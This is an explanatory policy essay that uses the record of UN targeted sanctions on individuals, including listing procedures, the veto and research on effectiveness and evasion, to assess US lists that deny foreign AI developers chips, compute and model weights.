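# What UN sanctions on individuals suggest for lists that deny access to AI compute and model weights

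## The basics of sanctions lists, computing power and model weights

A sanctions list is an official list of people and organisations with whom others must limit or end certain dealings. The United Nations Security Council, the body responsible for international peace and security, uses such lists against warlords, terrorist groups, arms dealers and the companies that serve them. A decision to add a person or organisation to a list is called a listing, and the person or organisation named is the target. Governments, above all the United States, now use a related kind of list to stop foreign companies from getting the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Many UN targets kept their money or continued to travel with help from friendly governments, relatives and companies. Whether AI companies can get around restrictions in the same way depends a good deal on what each kind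 of list requires people to do and what an AI company needs from others.

### From embargoes to named targets

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Within days the Security Council banned trade with both countries and required other states to freeze Iraqi and Kuwaiti assets. After the 1991 war it kept the embargo on Iraq to make the country give up its weapons of mass destruction. The embargo lasted almost thirteen years. Before it began, Iraq had imported roughly 70% of its food. In 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but talks with Saddam Hussein's government were slow, and supplies improved greatly only from March 1998.

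Reports of dying children did a lot to turn opinion against the embargo. In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran a large survey with the Iraqi government's cooperation. The results suggested that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Those figures were false. Surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011 all put the late-1990s rate near 40. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to get the embargo lifted.

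The hardship was still real, and the belief in mass child deaths changed policy whether or not it was true. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, call the debate one of the main reasons the Iraq sanctions were later redesigned. Their study of 152 countries links sanctions by single governments to higher mortality but finds no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions. This only weakly supports the newer, narrower UN measures, because the UN category also includes the old embargoes.

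The embargo also stopped giving Iraq a reason to comply, a fault that matters more for lists. *The 2004 Roundtable on UN Sanctions against Iraq* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2005) reports the views of officials and scholars who had worked on the case. In their account, a large part of Iraq's illegal weapons capacity was gone by 1997. Then Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the idea that disarmament alone should end the sanctions, and Congress backed opposition groups. Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Naming individual targets doesn't solve this problem, but it makes it easier to solve, because the Council can remove one name and leave the rest.

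The Security Council moved from broad embargoes to narrower measures in stages, trying them during the 1990s in civil wars such as those in Somalia, Liberia and Angola. *UN Sanctions* (2013), by the research organisation Security Council Report, attributes the shift to the harm to civilians and the failure of embargoes to single out the people who most threatened peace. Switzerland sponsored work on the practical design of financial measures, Germany on arms and travel measures, and Sweden on monitoring. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council greatly expanded its listing of individuals.

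According to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions*, the UN Security Council has imposed no country-wide embargo since 1994. *Understanding United Nations targeted sanctions* (2015) finds that being able to name individuals and armed groups let the Council apply sanctions in more types of crisis.

### What a UN listing requires of other people

UN Security Council sanctions bind all 193 member states, as UK Finance (2023), the trade body of British banks, explains. The Council has no banks or border posts of its own, so the states have to turn the sanctions into duties for banks, border officials and sellers of goods.

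Those people work from the entry. The UN Security Council's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions* (2026) includes a Qatari man listed in January 2015. His entry gives six spellings of his name that the UN grades as good quality, a weaker alias, his birthplace, an identity number and the number of an expired passport. A person can change some of these details, though not a birthplace, while a company can change nearly all of the equivalent details by filling in forms.

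An **asset freeze** requires everyone holding a target's funds or property to block their use, without taking ownership of them. CFATF's *Recommendation 6*, a standard published by the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body, requires countries to freeze a target's funds without delay and to ensure that nobody makes new funds available to the target, directly or indirectly. Legally, targets can't avoid a freeze by putting property in someone else's hands. The 2024 resolution on Islamic State and Al-Qaida covers funds from property that targets control indirectly or through people acting for them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024).

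Most of a bank's work on sanctions is matching names. Software compares customers and payments with the list, staff check whether a possible match is the right person, and the bank blocks the account if it is. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions. Its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) tells banks to put blocked money in a separate account that earns interest and to report it within ten business days. The target still owns the money but can't use it.

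A **travel ban** requires states to stop a listed person from entering or crossing their territory. The version reproduced by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, leaves a large gap because no state has to turn away its own nationals. There are also exceptions for court proceedings and for trips approved by the sanctions committee, the group of Council members that runs the regime. Border officers get some help from Interpol, the international police organisation, which had over 600 special notices on UN targets by 2023, according to the United Nations (2023). Even so, Security Council Report suspects that travel bans are the most widely violated UN measure. In 2013 border officers had to look for 517 banned people, while international flights carried more than a billion passengers a year.

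An **arms embargo** forbids people to supply a target with weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, spare parts, or technical advice or training for military activities. States must apply it to sales from their territory, to their nationals abroad, and to ships and aircraft under their flag. The embargo binds the seller and has to take effect before delivery. It doesn't require a target to give back weapons it already has.

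Private firms often go further than the law requires. United Nations University describes banks that refuse all business with a country because they can't tell whether a payment might benefit a target. A measure that the Council aimed at a few dozen people can then affect millions. A cloud company that can't tell who is behind a customer account would have a similar reason to refuse all customers from a country.

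### Export-control lists

An export-control list resembles the arms embargo much more than the asset freeze, because it restricts what others may supply to the target but doesn't affect property the target already has. The main American one is the **Entity List**, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. It names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled US items without a licence. The BIS rule covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, and the items covered differ from entry to entry. The rule doesn't require anyone to freeze assets, so under this list alone a listed company can keep its bank accounts and continue using chips it has already bought.

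OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), is much closer to the UN model. Americans must block the property of anyone on it and generally may not deal with them. OFAC defines property broadly enough to include intangible assets. If a company on the SDN List stored an AI model with an American cloud provider, the provider would probably have to lock the files. It would have no such duty if the company were only on the Entity List.

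The two traditions also differ in whom they name. The Entity List began in February 1997 as a warning to exporters about customers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction (BIS, 2009). The grounds for listing later widened to cover national security and foreign policy in general. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, counted only 32 people among the list's more than 3,200 entries in May 2026. Nearly all the rest are companies and other organisations, plus 19 addresses listed without a name, which BIS can add when several listed firms share an address. The UN's asset freezes in 2013 covered 575 people and 414 organisations, and half of those organisations were listed under the Iraq sanctions regime. The UN record is therefore mostly evidence about how people behave under a listing, whereas the lists that matter for AI mostly name companies.

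The UN has no known sanctions list for AI developers as of December 2026. The UN sanctions programmes that OpenSanctions catalogued in April 2025 concerned armed conflicts and political crises, North Korea's weapons, and terrorism. The Security Council is unlikely to have added one for AI developers since then, because a new programme needs a resolution, and the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto it. A firm that builds AI could still be on a UN list for another reason, such as helping a weapons programme.

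### What an AI developer needs, and who controls it

A modern AI model consists mainly of **model weights**, numbers that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training on a huge body of text, images or other data. Training takes **compute**, the processing power of specialised chips. A computer combines the trained weights with a user's request to produce an answer.

The amount of compute is roughly the number of chips, times their speed, times how long they run. So 10,000 chips running for 90 days can do about as much work as 30,000 of the same chips running for 30 days, if the connections between them are good enough. A developer that gets fewer chips than it wants can often make up for it by running them longer, so a restriction on chips may delay a model without preventing it.

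Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, which gives a handful of governments strong control over supply. Data centres, which house, power and cool the chips, have many more owners. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of them, some AI developers have their own, and smaller operators run others around the world under the host government's rules. A developer without its own data centre can rent compute from any of these owners willing to rent to it.

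The company that trains a model controls its weights at first, though some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. Skilled staff are harder to control than computing power or weights. An employer can bind them by contract and a government can refuse them a visa, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave.

What a list can achieve depends on whether anyone can still cut the target off once it is listed. A target is safest when it physically holds the chips, because they can run in its own building for years without the seller's permission. **Remote access** means using chips in a data centre over a network without owning or holding them. The owner can close a remote customer's account at any time if it knows who the customer really is. But governments wrote export controls with shipments in mind, and a customer who logs in from abroad receives no shipment. A US rule of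 November 2026 partly closes this gap.

Possessing a model's weights also gives lasting control, and weights are far easier to move than chips. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model, modify it and pass it on, and the developer can't revoke the copy. Running the model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it did.

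A customer who uses a model through its maker's service never receives the weights. The customer sends requests to computers the maker controls and gets answers back, so the maker can watch for misuse and cut off the customer's access. But the customer keeps the answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

### The comparison with UN sanctions

| UN sanctions | AI access | Why they might be alike | Where the likeness might fail |
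|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Cloud provider | Each supplies something the target needs and can stop | Banks have long had legal duties to identify customers; cloud providers have had fewer |
| Money | Compute | The target can do little without it | Cutting off compute after training leaves the finished model intact |
| Front company | Affiliate (a company linked to another by ownership) | A different name obtains what the target can't | An affiliate may be a real business with its own staff and customers |
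| Travel | Relocation | Crossing a border can put the target beyond a rule's reach | A company can register abroad while its staff stay at home |

The comparison between banks and cloud providers looks the strongest. In both cases, the target benefits only if an outside firm keeps cooperating, and that firm has a licence, a reputation or US business to lose. The comparison gets weaker as a developer moves from rented compute to its own chips, much as an asset freeze does little to someone who keeps cash at home.

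The table has no row for model weights because no standard UN measure deals with property that the target can copy. A bank can freeze an account because the money is an entry in the bank's records and the customer needs the bank's help to spend it, but someone who has copied a file can keep it without anyone's help. The closest UN measure is probably the arms embargo's ban on technical advice and training, which also has to work before the knowledge is passed on.

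## How names are put on a list

A single government can usually stop the UN from adding a name to a sanctions list. The US can add a company to its Entity List by a majority vote of four or five agencies, even if the company's own government objects. These voting rules explain a lot about who ends up on each list, and they are the main reason to expect national governments, rather than the UN, to draw up any list of AI developers.

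### From a resolution to national law

A UN listing usually begins with a Security Council resolution that creates a sanctions regime, the set of measures for one conflict or threat. The Council adopts the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state. The resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

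Most UN Security Council resolutions that set up sanctions on individuals name nobody. *UN Individual Sanctions Listing and Delisting Patterns* (Niederberger and Biersteker 2022) explains that the Council sets out the conduct that can lead to a listing and leaves the names to a sanctions committee. The Council typically also appoints a Panel of Experts, investigators who report to the committee on violations. Many committees wait for the panel's first report before naming anyone, which gives people who expect to be listed time to move their money.

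Any member state can propose a name at any time, but it must send a detailed statement of the case. In its guidance for the Guinea-Bissau regime, the UN Security Council also encourages states that propose an organisation to propose the people who run it. This seems especially useful for companies, because a director who is listed along with a firm stays on the list after closing it and opening another. The Entity List mostly lacks this safeguard because it names very few people.

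The committee then decides by consensus. Every Council member has a seat, according to the Haiti committee's rules in the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023). Reaching consensus can involve little discussion. Under the Iran committee's rules, in the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737*, the chair may circulate a written proposal and give members five working days to object, or as few as two in an urgent case. Consensus therefore means only that no member objected, and some may have thought the evidence was weak.

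The committee's decision rule is stricter than the Council's because any of the fifteen members can block a name, including the ten elected members that serve for two years. The Council can pass a resolution without the support of six members, provided no permanent member votes against it.

Niederberger and Biersteker stress that the Council and its committees have no duty to list everyone who meets the criteria, and some regimes have more criteria than names. A committee can list one militia leader and leave out another who did the same things, so absence from a UN list is weak evidence of good conduct.

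After the decision, the UN issues a press release and publishes a summary of its reasons. In March 2026, for example, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced the listing of a man whom the *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2026) describes as an Iraqi who managed Islamic State's finances. Biersteker and van den Herik's *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (2026) points out that individuals have no legal standing before the committee, so listed people can't argue their case there.

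In the last step, states apply the UN listing under their own laws. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia generally copy UN names onto their own lists. Canadian law makes the UN lists binding automatically. The United States often has no single programme that corresponds to a UN regime, so it spreads the names across several of its own programmes. A bank may therefore have to act on the same UN decision sooner in one country than in another.

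### Iran, North Korea and the return of old names

For Iran and North Korea, the Council has often skipped the committee and put names directly into resolutions, usually in an annex, as it tightened sanctions in response to advances in their nuclear and weapons programmes. Niederberger and Biersteker think that a name in a Chapter VII resolution has more symbolic weight than a committee decision, which can look administrative. The voting rule is also easier to meet, since only a permanent member can block the names alone.

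In 2015, as part of a nuclear deal with Iran, the Council lifted its earlier sanctions but agreed on an unusual way to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). Their notice gave the Council 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions off. Without such a vote, the law firm HFW explains, the sanctions would return automatically. Russia and China opposed the return but could not veto it, because a veto could only stop the Council from keeping the sanctions off. Afghanistan International's *UN Sanctions On Iran Reimposed After Decade As Snapback Mechanism Takes Effect* reports that the two countries proposed a delay and lost. Russia's foreign minister later called the sanctions illegal.

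The UN sanctions on Iran came back on 27 September 2025 with 43 individuals and 78 organisations, all listed before July 2015. Governments had to pass the names on, as Sri Lanka's financial intelligence unit did in its *UNSCR 2231 Update Notice*. The Council of the European Union wrote the names into EU law within two days through *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1982* (2025). The change was smaller for British banks because the UK already had 78 of the 121 names on its own list (UK government, 2025). It probably mattered more in countries that have no Iran sanctions of their own.

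The restored entries were also old. Iran Watch (2025), which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, had found dead people and defunct or renamed companies on an earlier UN list for Iran, and it sees similar faults in the revived one. One man on the UN Security Council's 2026 list was first listed in March 2008, for enrichment work at Natanz, a nuclear site. His entry has no birth date, nationality or passport number, so a bank has little except his name to check against its customers. A list of technology companies would probably go out of date much faster.

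### Who the UN has listed

According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the first individual the Council listed was Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, in April 2000. Niederberger and Biersteker start with Osama bin Laden, whom the Council added that December. They count 1,486 targets from 2000 to December 2021, of which 970 were still on a list, 714 of them individuals and the other 256 firms, government departments and armed groups. The total may be slightly low, because their figures for the separate regimes add up to 1,523, and the difference of 37 equals the number of Iranian names removed.

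| Date | Individuals | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 714 | 256 | 970 |
| March 2025 | 684 | 193 | 877 |
| Iran names restored in September 2025 | 43 | 78 | 121 |
| March 2025 plus the restored names | 727 | 271 | 998 |

The March 2025 figures come from the *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2025), which had no section for Iran because the previous Iran list had expired in 2023. The last row is a sum that leaves out other changes since March 2025, so it only approximates the current number.

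In 2021, the sanctions regimes for Islamic State and Al-Qaida, North Korea, the Taliban, Iraq and Iran accounted for 823 of the 970 names. Those for Mali and South Sudan had eight names each. Any average across all UN listings therefore mostly reflects listings related to terrorism, weapons programmes and the former Iraqi government.

The Council has also listed fewer new people in recent years. From 2019 to 2021 it removed more names than it added. Niederberger and Biersteker attribute the low number of new listings at least partly to greater tension among Council members, as one would expect when any member can block a name. Some regimes' lists change little. The committee for the Central African Republic, for example, reported no changes to its list in December 2025 (United Nations, *No Changes Made to Central African Republic Sanctions List*, 2025).

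In *Targeting the Right Targets?*, Wallensteen and Grusell (2012) sorted nearly 450 listed individuals into categories. They found that over time the criteria for listing became more specific while the people named became less senior, and many of them were middlemen. The Council did list Laurent Gbagbo, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, in March 2011, but Wallensteen and Grusell don't think this changes the trend, since his position was already very weak.

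Some of this fall in seniority could come from longer lists. A country has only a few top leaders, so a committee that keeps adding names will soon reach their subordinates and suppliers. But the Libya regime suggests that the Council also changed its aims. In 2011 it listed Muammar Gaddafi, his family and his main supporters, and in 2018 it added five migrant smugglers. The 2018 listings also show that the Council doesn't always stay within its more specific criteria. Niederberger and Biersteker note that the regime had no criterion for migrant smuggling, though the listings fitted the Council's habit of targeting the money behind conflicts.

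A target's seniority affects what a listing can achieve. A president can call off an offensive in return for sanctions relief. An arms dealer has no such power, but listing him may interrupt supplies until the buyer finds another dealer. Whether a middleman reforms is therefore a poor measure of success, which affects how to read the compliance rates for UN targets. Similarly, if the United States lists a small trading company that resells chips, a useful measure of the listing's effect is how long the company's customers need to find another seller.

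### How the United States adds a company

The procedure for the Entity List is in the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for exports of commercial goods and technology that may also have military uses. An End-User Review Committee decides which names to add. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these agencies can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.

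A majority can add a name, but changing or removing an entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the President. BIS then publishes the decision in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and the listing normally takes effect immediately. The company usually gets no official warning and no chance to stock up first, unlike people who expect to be named under a new UN regime, who can prepare before the first names are listed.

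The legal standard is fairly low. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts it can state, that a party's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A significant risk that the party will become involved in such activities is also enough, so the committee doesn't have to show that a company has done anything wrong.

The main AI and chip companies added between 2019 and early 2025 were Chinese:

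| Date | Companies | Business | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Telecoms equipment and chips | Alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek | Face and speech recognition | Part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| December 2020 | SMIC | Chip manufacturing | Ties to China's military industry |
| December 2022 | Cambricon | AI chip design | Ties to bodies that support the Chinese military |
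| October 2023 | Biren, Moore Threads | AI chip design | Chips that could serve weapons development and surveillance |
| January 2025 | Zhipu | Language models | AI research that helps modernise the Chinese military |

The two earliest decisions in the table concerned specific conduct. By 2023 the reason for listing a company was closer to how its products could be misused, which gives the company much less to correct. SenseTime could in principle stop selling surveillance systems in Xinjiang, but Biren can't stop designing powerful AI chips without giving up its business. A listing like Biren's may still slow a company down, but it is unlikely to persuade the company to change. The Iraq embargo developed the same weakness once Iraq could no longer expect disarmament to end it.

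*Are European Union sanctions “targeted”?* (Portela, 2016) finds that court cases over fair procedure led the European Union to change its listing criteria in ways that may have made its sanctions less targeted. Officials who expect to defend a listing in court have good reason to base it on what a company makes, which is easier to prove than what its customers did with the product.

### The veto and AI developers

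UN practice is a poor guide to how governments will choose which AI companies to list. Niederberger and Biersteker observe that no permanent member is under UN sanctions, because each holds a veto. The United States and China could protect their AI developers by vetoing the creation of a sanctions regime, and if one existed, either could still block any name from being listed by its committee.

The veto protects governments more reliably than it protects their citizens. The UN Security Council's list includes Abdul Haq, a Chinese national born in Xinjiang, who was added in April 2009 by the committee on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. China has a permanent seat on the committee, so it can't have maintained an objection. It had no reason to object, because he led a Uyghur militant group that China regards as a terrorist organisation. Britain must also have allowed the 2016 listing of a Libyan member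 of Al-Qaida whose entry gives a British passport number.

In March 2018 China also accepted the North Korea committee's listing of shipping companies based in Shanghai and Weihai for carrying North Korean coal. But these companies were small and had helped a third country break sanctions that China itself had voted for. Permanent members seem willing to accept the listing of nationals they consider enemies and firms they can easily do without. A leading AI developer fits neither description, so a more plausible UN target would be a small Chinese or American company that supplied AI tools to a listed armed group.

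When the Security Council can't agree, governments list people themselves. In 2021 the UN had 45 targets under its regime for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each had 56. Western governments have also sanctioned Russians and Chinese officials whom the UN could never list. The US Entity List is also a national measure. The United States can add Chinese targets to it without Beijing's consent, but Beijing doesn't help enforce it, whereas a UN listing legally obliges the target's own government to act.

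American developers are outside both systems, because the Entity List names foreign parties. A UN list that covered them would need the US government's agreement in advance. Such agreement is possible, since all five permanent members accepted a procedure in the 2015 Iran deal that none of them could later veto. But that procedure applied to sanctions on Iran, and giving up the veto over measures against their own companies would be a far bigger concession.

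## What UN listings did to the people listed

UN listings often made life harder for the people listed, but seldom made them do what the Security Council wanted. A list can still be worth having if it only hinders its targets, and that may be the most the United States can expect from listing a chip designer like Biren. In much of the research on sanctions, though, only a change in behaviour counts as success.

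### Three aims, scored separately

The main exception is the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials led by Thomas Biersteker in Geneva and Sue Eckert at Brown University. It judged UN sanctions since 1991 against three aims. Sanctions **coerce** when they get a target to change its behaviour, for example by joining peace talks. They **constrain** when they make it harder for a target to carry on by depriving it of money, arms or other means. They **signal** when they publicly mark some conduct as a breach of an international norm, which may also isolate the target.

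Some sanctions regimes last for decades and change a great deal, so the Consortium split 23 regimes into 63 episodes. A new episode usually starts when a Council resolution changes the type of sanctions, the target or the purpose. Sierra Leone, for example, has five episodes. Researchers coded each episode on 290 variables (Biersteker 2015, *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*).

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook scores each aim on its outcome and on how much sanctions contributed to it. For coercion, the outcome score runs from 1, where the target ignores the Council, to 5, where it meets all the main demands. The contribution score runs from 0, where sanctions made things worse, to 5, where they mattered more than anything else. An episode counts as effective if it scores at least 4 on outcome and at least 3 on contribution. The contribution threshold is fairly lenient, because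 a 3 means only that sanctions reinforced other measures.

| Aim | What counts as effective | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | The target meets most or all of the Council's demands | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constrain | The target's costs rise and it changes its strategy | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signal | The Council states the norm and the target suffers strong stigma | 27% | 30% | 43% |

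Across all three aims, the UN succeeded in 38 of 175 attempts, or 22%. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues give the same figure in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (2018). This average isn't very informative, because getting a warlord to disarm is much harder than publicly calling on him to do so. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) gives higher rates of 42% for constraining and 43% for signalling, but it is a preliminary paper on 56 episodes, and the final figures replace those rates.

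Only five episodes count as successful coercion. According to Biersteker, sanctions in four of them helped bring about elections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire, get UN peacekeepers into rebel territory in Sierra Leone, and stop Eritrea from arming the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia. The fifth is probably Libya, which handed over suspects in an airliner bombing. Each demand was specific, and the target could meet it and survive. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that targets comply more readily with narrow demands. With so few successes, misjudging two episodes would change the success rate to about 6% or 14%.

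These rates also apply to whole packages of measures. Individual sanctions were part of 73% of the episodes, and embargoes on arms imports were part of 87%. Diplomacy accompanied the sanctions in 97% of cases, and military force in more than half. The Consortium's figures therefore don't measure how often listing a particular person works.

According to Portela and Van Laer's *The Design and Impacts of Individual Sanctions* (2022), Wallensteen and Grusell studied listed individuals and estimated that individually targeted sanctions brought compliance in 20% to 34% of cases, no better than other sanctions. Wallensteen and Grusell blame the choice of targets, too few of whom were leaders. Their estimate may not conflict with the Consortium's 10%, because the Consortium's rate for coercion rises to 20% when it includes mixed cases, in which targets made significant concessions.

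### Where constraint worked

The sanctions on Al-Qaida show why each aim should be scored separately. After September 2001 the UN resolutions made no specific demands on the group's leaders, because nobody expected them to comply, so the sanctions could only fail as persuasion. But Biersteker reports that Al-Qaida almost entirely lost the ability to move money across borders through banks. That doesn't show that the group ran out of money, since cash and informal money dealers remained. Biersteker also reports that sanctions constrained their targets in two-thirds of the episodes concerned with terrorism.

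Sanctions also cut off money elsewhere. In Angola, an arms embargo and a ban on diamond sales deprived the UNITA rebels of what they needed to keep fighting. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo's government lost access to its central bank accounts, which Biersteker calls decisive in constraining it. Each target depended on a continuing flow of money or goods that outsiders could interrupt, just as anyone who rents compute depends on continued access to it.

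The Consortium's results for weapons programmes are much less encouraging. In seven episodes aimed mainly at stopping Iran and North Korea from developing weapons, UN sanctions were not effective at coercing, constraining or signalling. These episodes seem the closest UN parallel to restricting an AI industry, because both countries had governments determined to continue, skilled engineers and years to find substitutes.

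The zero may be too pessimistic a guide to chip restrictions. The scores stop at 1 January 2014, according to the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions*, so they miss the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Biersteker notes that many people credit the promise of sanctions relief with helping the talks. Leading AI chips also come from very few suppliers, which should make them easier to withhold than most parts for a weapons programme. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that chip restrictions would hold back a determined state for long.

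### Counting evasion

The Consortium also coded how targets responded to sanctions. Its codebook lists eight methods of evasion, including forged documents, front companies, relatives' bank accounts and refusing inspections. It separately lists seven ways of coping, including stockpiling, trading through third countries, pressing trade partners not to enforce the sanctions, and developing new technology. An AI company would probably rely at least as much on coping as on evasion. It could buy chips before being listed, rent compute abroad or switch to domestically made chips, and some of that may be legal.

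The data record each method as a yes or a no for a whole episode, so they can show that a target used a relative's account but not how much money went through it. A yes also doesn't mean that the sanctions failed. On the Consortium's scale for constraint, sending trade through a third country is a sign that the target's costs have risen slightly, because a direct route would have been cheaper. Similarly, a smuggled chip is evidence against a restriction only to the extent that the buyer got it quickly and at close to the normal price.

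Evasion also does wider harm. Biersteker reports that corruption and crime increased in 69% of episodes, and that sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule in 54%. Authoritarian governments can decide who bears the losses, and they tend to spare their supporters.

### What former targets said

The Consortium's scores come from outside observers. Van Laer travelled to Côte d'Ivoire and Zimbabwe in 2018 to find out how sanctions felt to their targets, and interviewed six Ivorians and five Zimbabweans who had formerly been sanctioned. The UN had listed only two of them, both Ivorians. The other four Ivorians had been on the European Union's list, and the Zimbabweans on the EU and US lists, so most of this evidence concerns Western sanctions.

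The Ivorian crisis began when Gbagbo refused to hand the presidency to Alassane Ouattara after the November 2010 election. By January 2011 the EU had listed 85 people. In March the UN added five names to the three it had listed earlier. In April Ouattara's forces arrested Gbagbo with UN and French support.

The sanctions disrupted lives. One Ivorian described struggling to pay the rent and having children out of school, and another stopped receiving a salary. A Zimbabwean spoke of debt and a failing business. One of the two Ivorians on the UN list, a senior politician, said, "There was no way of evading the sanctions." The travel ban was a serious political handicap for him because his party needed contacts abroad to recover.

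His remark reflects unusually strong enforcement in West Africa. The region's main political bloc suspended Côte d'Ivoire, and in December 2010 the regional monetary union gave Ouattara authority over the country's dealings with the union's central bank. After Ouattara took power, his government kept the asset freezes in force. The politician therefore faced hostile governments both in the region and at home. A target whose allies still govern is in a much better position, so his experience is weak evidence of how a listing would affect a company that its government wants to protect.

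Some of the eleven said that sanctions had made them trust Western countries and international institutions less, but none said that sanctions had changed their political views in any other way. The senior politician became more moderate after Gbagbo's arrest, but attributed this to the state of the country. The other Ivorian on the UN list, a former youth leader, said that the sanctions had no effect on his actions. He also said that without the travel bans his side could have taken its fight to the wider region, so the bans may have constrained him without changing his views.

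Portela and Van Laer summarise two older interviews with people on UN lists, which suggest the same thing. A lawyer from Sierra Leone lost professional standing but kept his political allegiances. A former Liberian minister said that being listed had proved his loyalty to the country's leaders.

Sanctions also drew some targets closer together. The EU's list for Zimbabwe reached 203 people in January 2009 and covered nearly the whole ruling elite, which left few insiders who could gain by breaking away. One former minister said that being left off the list would have made him feel his part in the liberation struggle had gone unrecognised. In Côte d'Ivoire, hardliners treated the removal of moderates from the sanctions list as proof that the moderates had sold out. A country's AI companies might also draw together if another government listed most of the leading ones at once, though companies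 compete for customers and may be quicker than politicians to profit from a rival's trouble.

Several targets learned of their listing from newspapers or did not know about it until the interview. Others didn't know why they were on a list or how to get off. The EU published its notices in its official journal, which the interviewees hadn't seen. People can hardly negotiate over a demand they never received, so poor communication may explain some of the failure to coerce. An AI company would be unlikely to miss an Entity List entry, because its suppliers would stop delivering.

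The interviews have a serious selection bias, as Portela and Van Laer acknowledge. Van Laer could interview only people he could find who agreed to talk, and some of them introduced him to others. Those who agreed may have had little influence over policy or wanted to protest about their treatment. Commanders and arms dealers, who probably knew the most about evasion, are missing. Politicians also have an obvious reason to deny giving in to foreign pressure. The accounts of disruption seem more reliable than the accounts of unchanged minds, partly because some interviewees went to court to get off the EU's list, which they are unlikely to have done if being listed hadn't harmed them.

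### How to measure constraint on compute

Denying compute to an AI developer is mainly meant to constrain it, since a shortage of chips slows training whatever the company's managers think of American policy. The compliance rates of 10% and 20% to 34% are therefore the wrong measure, and a listing hasn't necessarily failed if the company publicly refuses to change course. The 27% rate for constraint is more relevant, but it covers sanctions on everything from diamonds to missile parts and can't be used to predict how well denying chips would work.

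The Consortium's five-point scale offers a better start. The right-hand column below is one way to adapt it to compute.

| Score | Effect on a UN target | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No visible constraint | Buys and rents as much compute as before at the same price |
| 2 | Higher costs that the target can easily manage | Pays middlemen a little more, with no delay to its models |
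| 3 | Slightly higher costs, some delay or trade through third countries | Trains in data centres abroad and finishes some models months late |
| 4 | Higher costs and small changes of strategy | Cancels some projects or moves them to weaker chips |
| 5 | Much higher costs and real changes of strategy | Gives up training its largest models |

Under the Consortium's rule, a listing would have to score at least 4 to count as effective. If a listed company had to train its models abroad and finished a few months late, the result would be mixed at best.

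To apply the scale, researchers would have to estimate how much compute the company would have had without the listing and compare that with what it has from all sources, including rented chips, affiliates and domestic suppliers. Growth alone is weak evidence, because a listed company that doubles its compute in a year is still constrained if it would otherwise have tripled it.

The next step is to convert the loss of compute into a delay. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. A company limited to half its rivals' compute would reach that result about one year after them, and a company limited to a quarter would reach it two years after them. If methods improve faster, the same shortage causes a shorter delay.

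It is harder to tell how much the listing itself contributed. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China in general, so a listed Chinese company might be short of chips even without the listing. The most useful comparison is probably with similar unlisted Chinese developers, before and after the listing date. This comparison is imperfect because the US government doesn't choose names at random and may pick companies that were already growing unusually fast.

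Results also depend on when researchers measure them. A stockpile can hide a shortage for the first year or two, and domestic chips may relieve it later. Using data mostly on countries, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of successful sanctions changed behaviour in their first year, while over 60% of failed sanctions lasted more than three years. Part of that gap exists because governments usually lift sanctions that have succeeded. But targets also adapt, and the scale can miss the long-run effects. A company that switches to domestic chips would score a 4 for changing its strategy, even if its orders help build an industry that weakens the next restriction.

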